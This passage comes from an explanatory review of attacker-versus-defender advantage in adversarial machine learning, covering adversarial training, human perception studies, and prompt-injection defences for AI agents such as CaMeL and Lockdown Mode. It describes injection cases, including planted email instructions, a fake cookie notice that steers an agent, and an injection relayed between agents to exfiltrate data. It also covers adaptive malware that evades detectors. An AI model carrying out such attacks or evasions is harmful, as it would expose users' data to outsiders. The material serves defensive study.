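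Certificates of both kinds cover only the changes the defender has specified. A sticker on a road sign is far too large a change for them to cover, and no measure of a change's size separates a harmless email from one that contains an injection. The attacker can still respond to a proof by choosing an attack it doesn't cover. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no defence yet combines scale, proof and practical robustness against the range of attacks that deployed systems face.

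### One success against a universal claim

Others reply that the record exaggerates the attackers' lead because researchers judge the two sides by different standards. An attack paper needs only one success, perhaps on one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence paper has to show that its method works across models and datasets and against adaptive attackers, without making the system slow or inaccurate. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that these standards discourage work on defence and make threats look worse than they are. For instance, attacks that reconstruct private training data from a model's updates often work best when each update comes from a single training example.

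To measure the imbalance, Zhang classified the works cited in 16 surveys of AI security and found 644 on attack and 518 on defence. The ratio depends heavily on which surveys are included. A survey of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while one on certified defences cites 19 and 162. The ratio also varies by venue. The cited works from security conferences and journals include about twice as many attack papers as defence papers, while those from three large machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML) include slightly more on defence. This suggests that the imbalance reflects reviewers' habits as well as the difficulty of the problem, though authors may also submit different kinds of work to different venues.

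It makes sense to hold defences to a stricter standard, because an attacker needs only one success. Selective publication can't explain the most one-sided result, in which Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they examined, because they reported on every defence they had initially selected.

Zhang's argument is more persuasive about what "broken" means. Researchers apply the word both to a defence that kept 0% accuracy under attack and to one that kept 55%, and they usually assume an attacker with more access, time and computing power than most real attackers have. An operator learns more from results like those of Jain and colleagues, which give a success rate for each number of attempts, than from a verdict that a defence has failed.

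### Whether secrecy helps the defender

If attackers benefit from studying a defence, the defender might do better to conceal it. Fenaux and colleagues estimated how much a defender loses by revealing whether an image classifier is hardened against attack. They compared a game in which the defender announces this with one in which both sides choose without knowing the other's choice.

With one of the attacks on ImageNet, a defender who announced a hardened model had an average error rate of 36.41%. The best secret plan was to choose at random, using a plain model about 22% of the time, which lowered the error rate to 36.07%. Across nine attacks and two datasets, announcing the model raised the defender's error rate in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could choose the best of the nine attacks, the announcement made no difference on CIFAR-10 and raised the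 error rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

These losses are small even though attackers do much better when their surrogate matches the target. A sensible defender hardens the model most of the time, so a sensible attacker will usually guess correctly without being told.

Concealing more of the design can make a larger difference. One of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, MELON, runs a second check hidden from the attacker. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge. But secrecy also hinders friendly testers, and Nasr and colleagues urge designers to make their defences easy for outsiders to attack, so that testers find weaknesses before real attackers do.

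## The view that the advantage comes from today's data and training

Some researchers accept that current models are vulnerable but expect them to become less so as data and training improve. They must first argue that real pictures don't meet the conditions of the geometric theorem, because better training would be pointless under those conditions.

### How tightly real pictures are packed

According to one version of the geometric argument, almost every input lies close to one that the classifier gets wrong. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this on real datasets in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* by looking for the arrangement of mistakes that would expose the fewest other pictures to attack.

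A mistake does the most harm in a dense cluster because many pictures lie near it. So the researchers grouped the training pictures into dense clusters, drew a box around each cluster, and treated everything outside the boxes as misclassified. They then counted the test pictures that were already outside the boxes or that a change of at most ε could move outside.

For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, they used 40 boxes to find an arrangement in which mistakes covered about 14% of the pictures and an attacker could reach a mistake from 29%. A leading robust model of the time got 12.7% of unaltered pictures wrong, and its robust risk, the share of pictures from which an attacker could reach a mistake, was 53%. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, with a much larger budget, the robust risk was 8.3% for the arrangement and 10.7% for the real model.

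Geometry could therefore explain most of the remaining risk on the digits, but it leaves about 24 percentage points unexplained on the photographs. Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that geometry is not the only reason the models are weak.

Their figures may also overstate how much vulnerability geometry requires, since a better arrangement of mistakes could expose fewer pictures to attack. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) found such an arrangement by replacing the boxes with a single flat cut and putting all the mistakes on one side. For a CIFAR-10 classifier that errs on about 5% of ordinary pictures, this raised the estimate of achievable robust accuracy from about 82% to above 93%.

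Neither team built such a classifier, and its mistakes would be unlike those of real models, which tend to err on pictures whose labels are doubtful. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore considers only classifiers whose mistakes fall on such pictures. This restriction makes the estimate more realistic and can only lower the robust accuracy that seems achievable.

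Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out what data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose a classifier gives one label to a ball of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions. The points that are safe from a change of length 0.1 form an inner ball of radius 0.9, which has only 0.9^1000, or about 10^−46, of the full volume. For nearly all members of the class to be safe, nearly all must lie in that inner ball.

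Pal and colleagues prove a similar result for regions of any shape. If a classifier withstands changes of length ε on all but a small share of inputs, then nearly all of at least one class must fit into a volume of at most

C · e^(−nε)

where n is the number of dimensions and C is the volume of the region to which the classifier gives that label.

With tight packing, a robust classifier exists if the classes are also far enough apart for the attacker's budget. The separation is needed because two classes could be packed into the same place. In one example, a class on the sphere lies within 0.1 of a single point, and its members' distances from that point are evenly spread. A flat cut separates this class from the other, and an attacker with a budget of 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of it across the cut. The class is infinitely dense at its centre, so the geometric theorem guarantees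 nothing about it.

Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are packed tightly, partly because people recognise them so reliably. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank high-resolution photographs to several sizes and found that the volume each class occupies falls exponentially as resolution rises. Real images therefore do not match what most of the geometric theorems assume.

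However, attacks also became easier as the resolution rose, even against models designed to resist them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether this comes from the design of neural networks or from the way geometry and data interact. Pal and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle this question, because it shows that a robust classifier can exist but doesn't give a general way to find it.

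### Why robust accuracy takes more examples

Training may miss a robust classifier because it has too few examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, demonstrate this with a simple model of data. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1:

x = y · θ + σ · g

Here θ is a fixed pattern that the learner doesn't know. Its length is √d, as it would be if each of its d numbers were 1 or −1. The list g is random noise from a standard bell curve, and σ sets its strength.

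Suppose d is 10,000 and σ is 5, so the noise in each number is five times as strong as the pattern. A learner can still do well with one labelled example. It multiplies the example by its label to get a rough estimate w of the pattern. To classify a new input, it uses w as the weights of a linear classifier and outputs +1 if the weighted sum is positive.

For a new input with label +1, the total averages about 10,000 and typically varies by about 2,550. Each clue is weak, but the 10,000 clues together are strong enough that the total falls below zero only about once in 20,000 inputs.

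An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.25, a twentieth of the noise, can lower the total by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in w. Those numbers are mostly noise, and their absolute values average about 4.1, so the total falls by about 10,200. That makes the classifier wrong more than half the time, although it was almost perfect on ordinary inputs.

More examples help because their noise partly cancels. If the learner averages four examples, the attacker can lower the total by only about 5,400, and the error rate under attack is about 0.03%. But the number of examples needed grows with d. With 100 million numbers per input and σ raised to 50, one example still gives nearly perfect ordinary accuracy, but averaging needs about 120 examples to keep the error rate under attack below 1%.

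In general, Schmidt and colleagues prove that when σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4), then up to constant factors, about ε²√d examples are enough for robust accuracy and no algorithm can succeed with fewer than about ε²√d / log d. With too few examples, even unlimited computing power or a cleverer design would not help, but more data would, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes the weakness is temporary.

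Some kinds of data need fewer extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues studied inputs in which every number is 1 or −1, similar to MNIST images, where most pixels are nearly black or white. A classifier that first rounds each number to 1 or −1 removes small changes and can again learn from a single example. Adding a rounding step to networks trained on MNIST greatly reduced the number of training images they needed.

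Schmidt and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs. It correctly classified nearly all the training pictures under attack. On new pictures, it scored about 87% without an attack and 47% under attack. The gap between its scores on attacked training pictures and attacked new ones suggests that the network needed more examples.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to make 300 million training pictures, compared with 50,000 in the original CIFAR-10 training set. Their best model classified 74% of images correctly under attack. It also took much more computation to train than most earlier models, so the result can't be credited to the extra data alone.

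### Adversarial training step by step

Schmidt's and Bartoldson's teams both used adversarial training, which approximates the defender's side of the leader-follower game. Training alternates between the two parts of the game's min-max formula, searching for the most damaging change δ to each picture and then for weights θ that keep the loss low even after that change.

In Bartoldson and colleagues' version, the software starts with a training picture and adds a small random change. It then calculates the gradient and moves every colour value by 2/255 in the direction that increases the model's loss:

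new δ = clip( old δ + (2/255) · sign of the gradient )

The clip operation cuts back any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original. The software repeats this step ten times, recalculating the gradient each time.

Next, the software runs the altered picture through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model's output moves closer to the correct label. Bartoldson and colleagues also include the unaltered picture in the loss, to preserve accuracy on unaltered pictures. The software then attacks the next batch of pictures from scratch, because changes that caused errors with the old weights may not cause errors with the new ones.

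The search makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Ten search steps can also miss the worst change, so the training doesn't prove that the finished model is robust.

Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models, published up to 2024, with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 when both the training and the attacks used the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The average gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. About half of the study's comparisons used a similar design because no figure was available for the exact one.

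The most robust CIFAR-10 model scored 75.3% under attack and 93.6% on unaltered pictures, while the best ordinary model scored 99.5% on unaltered pictures. The robust model therefore made about 13 times as many errors on unaltered pictures. This difference would make sense if, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, ordinary models rely partly on faint patterns that are useful but easy to reverse, because a model trained to ignore those patterns loses the information in them.

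Bunzel found that the gap has narrowed over the years, which fits the view that the weakness is temporary. But no robust model matched the best ordinary model on any of the datasets.

### Whether altered pictures can fool people

Optimists often point to people as proof that accurate and robust vision is possible. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether attacks developed on neural networks also affect people. They gave each of ten networks an extra layer that blurred pictures roughly as the eye does, then calculated changes to pictures that fooled all ten networks at once. The changes were as large as 32 steps out of 255, so people could see them.

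The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on attacked pictures than on pictures where the same change was applied upside down. When a picture showed neither of the two options, such as an aeroplane, and the attack pushed it towards "dog", participants chose "dog" over "cat" more often than chance.

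Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report what appears to be the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. The attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down changes, an effect size of 0.66 standard deviations.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants saw two altered versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like a given category, such as a cat. They chose the version that the attack had pushed towards that category roughly 53% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With two-step changes, participants in one experiment did so 52% of the time, while a network not used to design the changes did so 85% of the time.

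These small changes influenced people's choices, but participants still made few errors when asked what a picture showed, even with changes of 16 steps. Some earlier reports of agreement between people and networks may also have been misleading. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement fell to near chance after controlling for superficial clues, such as colour, and for the choice of possible answers.

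Attacks developed on robust models affect people much more strongly than attacks developed on ordinary ones. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people altered animal pictures for 200 milliseconds and offered nine answers. About 90% of the answers people chose no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The effects were similar at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Equally large changes developed on an ordinary network had little effect.

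The changes had a length of up to 30. A change of that length, spread evenly, shifts each colour value by about 20 steps, well above the usual budget of 8 for CIFAR-10. With changes that large, it is hard to say whether the attack fooled people or turned the picture into one of a different animal.

Elsayed and colleagues recognised that if the correct label is whatever an unhurried person says, then by definition no attack can fool unhurried people. To test whether people are robust, researchers need another standard of correctness, which may not exist for an altered photograph.

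### Nobody has attacked a person with full access

Gaziv and colleagues point out that nobody can mount a white-box attack on a person, because researchers can't read out the connections in a brain. The experiments on people therefore all use surrogate attacks.

Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations of why people do well when they have time to look. Human vision may be more robust, perhaps because it has feedback connections that most image classifiers lack. Or people may be just as vulnerable, but to changes that attacks developed on today's networks don't find.

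Experiments on monkeys come closer to a direct attack on a brain. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022, *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*) recorded from 21 sites in a part of a monkey's brain that helps it recognise objects. Over six days, they trained a network to predict how the sites would respond, and used it to find the small changes to images that would alter those responses most.

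The sites were about ten times less sensitive to these changes than comparable units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than those in adversarially trained networks. Their true sensitivity may be higher, because the researchers designed the attacks using an imperfect copy of the sites. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) reports that subtle changes to a scene's background can also steer a whole population of such neurons towards a chosen pattern of activity.

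This weakens the claim that brains are robust by nature, but it doesn't show that the monkey saw the wrong object. Recognition depends on many neurons together, so errors in some may not change the overall judgement.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) show in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* how much it matters whether an attack targets a particular system. They took four robust classifiers and generated pictures to which two of them confidently gave different labels. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit.

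Each classifier agreed with people only 49% to 51% of the time on pictures aimed at it, which is about chance, but 65% to 72% of the time on pictures aimed at other classifiers. A system can therefore look much more reliable when nobody has targeted it. Reznik and colleagues say that individual people may have similar hidden weaknesses, which would be very hard to find.

But being spared a direct attack does not explain all of people's advantage. Seventeen other robust classifiers, none of which the pictures targeted, agreed with individual participants 67% of the time on average. Participants agreed with one another 81% of the time. (These pictures were not small alterations of photographs, so the classifiers could fail on them and still be robust within their budgets.)

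Human vision shows that a visual system can withstand small changes developed on other systems much better than ordinary networks do. No one knows whether it could withstand an attacker with full access to it, so it is weaker evidence than optimists sometimes suggest.

### More than a decade without a general fix

Opponents reply that researchers have been working on the problem since 2013. Bartoldson and colleagues, who hoped to speed up progress, still described it in 2024 as "simple, long-studied, yet still unsolved". In Bunzel's comparison, attacks still succeed on about a quarter of the pictures against the best-scoring CIFAR-10 model, even though the pictures are tiny, there are only ten classes, and the attacker can change each picture only within a limit that the defender trained for.

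Optimists can point to steady progress in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which rose from 47% in 2018 to 75% by 2024. A perfect score may also be the wrong goal, because an attack can change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. In a small study with human viewers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that this was true of about 10% of the attacked pictures. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a CIFAR-100 example in which a change within the usual size limit led both a model and most human viewers to classify a house as a road. If the highest achievable score is about 90%, the remaining gap is closer to 15 points than 25.

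Progress is much harder to define for language models. Adversarial training on images needs a set of changes that leave the correct answer the same, and limiting changes to a small enough ε provides one. Text has no agreed equivalent. Adding just two words, "do not", to "pay this invoice" reverses its meaning, while rewording the whole sentence can leave the request unchanged.

Developers can train a language model on examples of attacks instead, but the examples cover only attacks people have already thought of. MetaSecAlign, which was trained this way, stopped nearly all of a fixed set of prompt injections but very few adaptive ones. The lack of a measure of distance between inputs also limits the pessimists' argument, because the geometric theorem needs one. Neither that theorem nor the progress on CIFAR-10 is strong evidence about whether language models can become robust.

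## The view that the advantage depends on the system around the model

A language model only produces outputs, and other software decides what happens next, so an operator may not need to know whether models can become robust. If an assistant obeys an instruction planted in an email but has no way to send anything out, the attacker gains little by fooling it. People who hold this view expect that attackers will still be able to fool models, and they put most of their effort into the parts of a system that an operator can design and check.

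### Planning for a model that can be fooled

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took this position in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued that the common comparison with SQL injection, in which an attacker plants database commands in text input, is dangerous. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely by marking a visitor's text as data, which the database never runs. Language models don't separate instructions from data, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

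David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own. Unlike an ordinary confused deputy, which engineers can repair, a language model is "inherently confusable". An operator should therefore assume that anyone who controls what the model reads can do whatever the model's tools can do. One simple rule is to lower the model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing. If the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model.

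The rule would have stopped EchoLeak, in which Microsoft's Copilot put an outsider's email and confidential company files into the same prompt. But an assistant that loses access to company files whenever it reads outside email can't answer many of the questions employees ask.

Two weeks after the NCSC's article, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely to ever be fully solved. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers lie, and the worker's employer expects some of the lies to work, so separate software limits the refunds.

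The same article describes a 2025 injection that posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user made one particular request. OpenAI says filters placed in front of an agent usually miss attacks this well developed, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

OpenAI instead looks for combinations of a source, which lets an outsider influence the agent, and a sink, which is an action that does harm in the wrong context. Its Safe Url software checks whether ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, the software either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and prompts the agent to find another way.

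Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that reached individual ChatGPT users in June 2026, goes further. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that the setting limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, as of early December 2026, the setting also turns off agent mode and deep research and may stop ChatGPT from displaying images, which is how EchoLeak sent out its stolen data.

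Planted instructions can still reach the model in Lockdown Mode and make its answers wrong. Data may still leak through connected apps or some new technique. The setting also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, welcomed the setting because its restrictions don't depend on an AI system's judgement, which an attacker could also subvert (Willison, 2026). He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against determined data theft. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, replied in effect that the setting is for people at higher risk, for whom the added protection is worth losing some features. Other users keep those features but remain at more risk.

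### CaMeL on one email task

Lockdown Mode removes the same tools whatever the user is doing. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps the tools but restricts what each one may do with each piece of data. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) works through the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

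An ordinary agent reads the email and then decides what to do, so an instruction in the email can change its decision. CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, which is conventional software that runs a program step by step:

1. The planning model sees the user's request but never the email. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
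2. The interpreter runs the first step and stores the email without showing it to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the address against a set of security policies.

Suppose the email also contains an instruction for the assistant to forward the user's invoices. The instruction may fool the second model, but that model can't forward anything, and the program has no step that forwards the invoices.

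The attacker could still make the second model return a false address for Bob. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that Willison's earlier design, the Dual LLM pattern of 2023, had this weakness. It separated the two models but didn't track the data that passed between them.

CaMeL therefore attaches permissions, called capabilities, to every value. These record where the value came from and who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. Bob's address came from an email, an untrusted source, so it counts as untrusted too. A policy might let the assistant fetch email at any time but send it only to trusted recipients. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the user to approve it.

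None of this requires a model to recognise an attack. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the central guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted text may affect which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a new step. Like a certified defence, the guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes, but it covers only the agent's actions and not the accuracy of its answers.

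*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) sets a standard for judging agents of this kind. It compares the real agent with an imaginary one that carries out the same plan under the same checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. This separates the effects of an injection from those of a bad plan or policy, which would affect both agents.

### What the guarantee costs

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks in the AgentDojo tests succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL. But when there was no attack, this version completed only 29 of 97 tasks, while the researchers' own system, SecureClaw, completed 59. CaMeL is a competing system, and their adaptation may understate how well it can perform. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL's reduction in task completion as comparatively modest in other AgentDojo evaluations. When they tested an extended version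 with five models, the reduction tended to be smaller with more capable models.

CaMeL's result of zero successful attacks out of 629 is weaker evidence than it looks, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed in advance, and adaptive attacks have defeated other defences that did almost as well on AgentDojo. CaMeL's design rules out whole classes of attack, which is a better reason to trust it.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The paper's own agent always enforces its checks, and it did about as well as CaMeL with its checks off. Attacks on the paper's agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

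Planning without seeing the screen is also difficult. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL for agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. The planning model has to prepare in advance for everything that might appear there. Its programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo tasks, and about half of each plan was fallbacks that never ran. At best, the system kept 57% of the performance of leading models.

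Some tasks can't be planned in advance. If a user asks an agent to follow the installation guide on a web page, or to do what a colleague's email asks, untrusted text has to determine the steps. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of such designs. The operator can refuse these tasks, ask the user to approve each step, or let the text determine the steps and give up the guarantee. OpenAI similarly advises users not to tell an agent to review their email and take whatever action is needed.

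Someone also has to write and update the policies. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden and warn that users who must approve many actions may start approving everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. According to SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, no mainstream software for running agents has adopted CaMeL.

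CaMeL checks its policies only when the program is about to use a tool, so it may do a lot of work before detecting that a plan breaks a rule. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs. For example, an operator could require a security team's approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network. If the program lacks this approval step, the checker finds the path that breaks the rule, and the planning model can write a new program. The checker simplifies loops to keep its task manageable, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

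### What a fixed plan leaves open

An attacker who can't change an agent's plan may still choose which path the agent takes through it. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Most plans for browsing the web include a step that closes cookie notices. In one attack, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice, and the agent followed its plan exactly when it clicked the notice and was taken to the attacker's site.

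Policies help less with clicks than with email. A command to send an email has a clear meaning, but a click might log the user in, delete a file or open a malicious page, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues tried two other checks, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm what the first one saw. They also designed an attack to exploit the weaknesses of each, so neither check is guaranteed to work.

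The guarantee can also fail when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no data policies enabled. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the information about job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the information to an outside address.

The agent that read the database and the agent coordinating the work both followed their plans. But the coordinator's request to the third agent contained the summary, including the planted instruction. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and added a step that emailed the data.

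To fix this, Peters-Gill and colleagues separated trusted instructions from untrusted data in the messages between agents. In tests with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with the fix. The standard attacks therefore rarely exploited the gap, but an attacker who knew about it could target it.

Tracking data is hard even inside one agent. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program changes it in a step that depends on a secret, but Garby and colleagues point out that leaving a variable unchanged can reveal just as much. For example, a program could leave a variable unchanged only if a customer's bank balance is above a certain figure. The unchanged variable would not be marked as secret, and the program could then use its value to determine whether to email an outsider.

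An attacker can't simply insert such code, because the planning model writes the program before the system reads any untrusted text. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL trusts the user's first prompt. If the user pastes in text from a malicious web page, the planning model reads it as part of the request.

### Layers that make attacks cost more

Even without a complete guarantee of security, an operator can still try to make attacks take more effort than they are worth. OpenAI trained a language model to look for prompt injections that work on its browser agent. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent on it. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and the attacking model revises the injection and tries again, several times if necessary. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that worked and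 uses them to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

This gives the defender some of the advantages that attackers usually have. OpenAI can see its models' weights and reasoning, which outsiders can't, and it has a lot of computing power. Its attacking model found strategies that were absent from its human testers' campaign and from outside reports, and some of them led the agent through dozens of harmful steps. But outsiders can still study each version after its release. The experiment that Help Net Security reported also suggests that the number of attacks such a programme finds is a poor measure of its success.

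Operators often add filters as well. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, screen what users send and what the model writes. Such filters take extra computation and sometimes block harmless requests, which limits how many an operator can add.

Three layered safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks would together let through only one attack in a thousand if their failures were unrelated. But an attacker who knows about the safeguards can design a single attack to pass all of them, as the researchers behind EchoLeak did.

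Willison objects that in application security, 99% is a failing grade, because the attacker's job is to find the remaining 1%. That criticism is fair for a safeguard that attackers can test as often as they like, but weaker if each attempt has some downside for them.

### What limits a real attacker

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attack attempts take resources, and that researchers tend to ignore this. The few recorded attacks on learned models mostly came from people who guessed or used rules of thumb, although researchers had published thousands of papers on sophisticated attacks. Of the 88 relevant papers at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% concerned computer vision and 80% reported experiments on standard test sets.

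Those papers often assume that the attacker sends an input to one model and immediately sees its output. A spammer on Facebook faces a system with many parts. Some inputs never reach a model, because simpler software recognises a known attack first. An outsider also may not learn whether, when or why a system reacted.

Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that calculating an adversarial example is less expensive than building the tool an attacker also needs, which must produce many different attacks with no obvious feature in common. Berlin saw little reason to prioritize adversarial attacks when so many ordinary ones already got past detection.

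This evidence mostly covers attacks that somebody noticed, so it may miss the most skilful attackers. It also dates from before language-model agents were common. An attacker can write a prompt injection in plain English, so the rarity of attackers who calculate gradients does little to protect an email assistant. Still, the injections that Google found on the open web in 2026 were also mostly simple.

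Attackers who can't see the whole system have to experiment, which gives the operator a chance to notice them. David C recommends recording an agent's failed attempts to use tools, because attackers will probably need to refine their attacks and the failures may reveal the attack early.

A simple model shows how much this could help. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and q the chance that the operator notices a failed one and closes the account. If these chances stay the same from one attempt to the next, the attacker succeeds before losing the account with probability

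p / [p + (1 − p) · q]

Without monitoring, a patient attacker eventually succeeds. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the operator notices 5% of failures, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being noticed falls to about 17%. That 1% is not far from the average success rate per attempt in Jain and colleagues' contests between leading models.

The benefit largely disappears if the attacker can open new accounts. With 20 accounts, each with an independent 17% chance of success, at least one succeeds about 97% of the time. The operator has to link the accounts, or fix the weakness after noticing the first attempts, so that losing one account also lowers the others' chances. Blocking the exact wording is not enough because, as David C points out, attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways.

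Attackers can also practise on freely available models, where the operator can't see them. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy showed that this works well for attacks on images, but Jain and colleagues found that successful prompt injections seldom worked when replayed on a different model.

If an operator's product runs on a model with downloadable weights, an attacker can practise on an exact copy of the model without leaving a trace in anyone's records. The operator can then keep secret only the rest of the system, such as the filters, policies and tools, which the attacker would still have to test on the live product.

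### Malware and a detector that respond to each other

Most experiments test an attacker against a defence that stays the same. In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) built adaptive malware and a detector that hunts it, and let several generations of the malware compete for survival on an isolated network. The malware, a small program, learned when to act and how to respond to signs of a defence. It could slow down, imitate common system tools, or replace itself with a version that looked different. On 31 July 2026, it stole files and stayed on a test machine running four widely used security products at the same time, and none of them detected it.

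Luo's detector uses behaviour to detect malware. It describes each event on a computer with eight labels, learns which combinations and sequences are normal, and combines this with four other statistical tests. It caught the malware 93% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 3.84%. At that rate, 10,000 harmless cases would produce 384 false alarms, and a few real attacks could easily go unnoticed among them.

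In the first round, the defence relied on a blacklist of known threats. It raised no alerts in 12 trials, so the malware needed no changes. In the second round, the behavioural detector searched the machines every 90 seconds and shut down any malware it found, and none of the nine variants survived. Adjusting only the malware's timing then left it worse off because of a fixed limit on its delays.

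Luo next allowed two of the malware's fixed settings to vary. In the fourth generation, one variant survived all three runs, completed its tasks and escaped detection in six rounds of searching. Its timing and installation method had changed, the two weaknesses that Luo's analysis of the detector had predicted.

This may be harder for real malware, since Luo could restore the machines after every round and let the next generation start again. On a company's network, a failed variant might lead the security team to remove the attacker. Luo concludes that the balance still favours a defender who concentrates on stopping malware from spreading. That is a large conclusion to draw from four generations in a laboratory, where one person built both sides and the defender failed to stop the last variant tested.

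## Whether noticing an attack is easier than withstanding it

An operator who can't stop attackers from fooling a model would still gain a lot from noticing when they do. A system can reject a suspicious picture, or hold an agent's action until a person has reviewed it, without working out the right answer. It only has to detect that something is wrong, which seems easier.

How well a detector can be expected to work depends on how one views the attacker's advantage. If the advantage is built into learning, a detector is one more learned model and should have similar weaknesses. If it comes from moving second, a detector will work until attackers have studied it. If it comes from today's data and training, better examples of attacks may produce better detectors. People who rely on the system around the model can accept a detector that misses some attacks, as long as its false alarms are rare.

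### The early hope and ten detectors

In 2017, detection looked promising. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples must differ statistically from ordinary data, because otherwise a model that does well on ordinary data would classify them correctly. They tested for this difference by comparing two sets of inputs. The test considers many functions that turn an input into a number and finds the one whose average differs most between the sets. If the gap is larger than chance would produce, the sets probably come from different sources.

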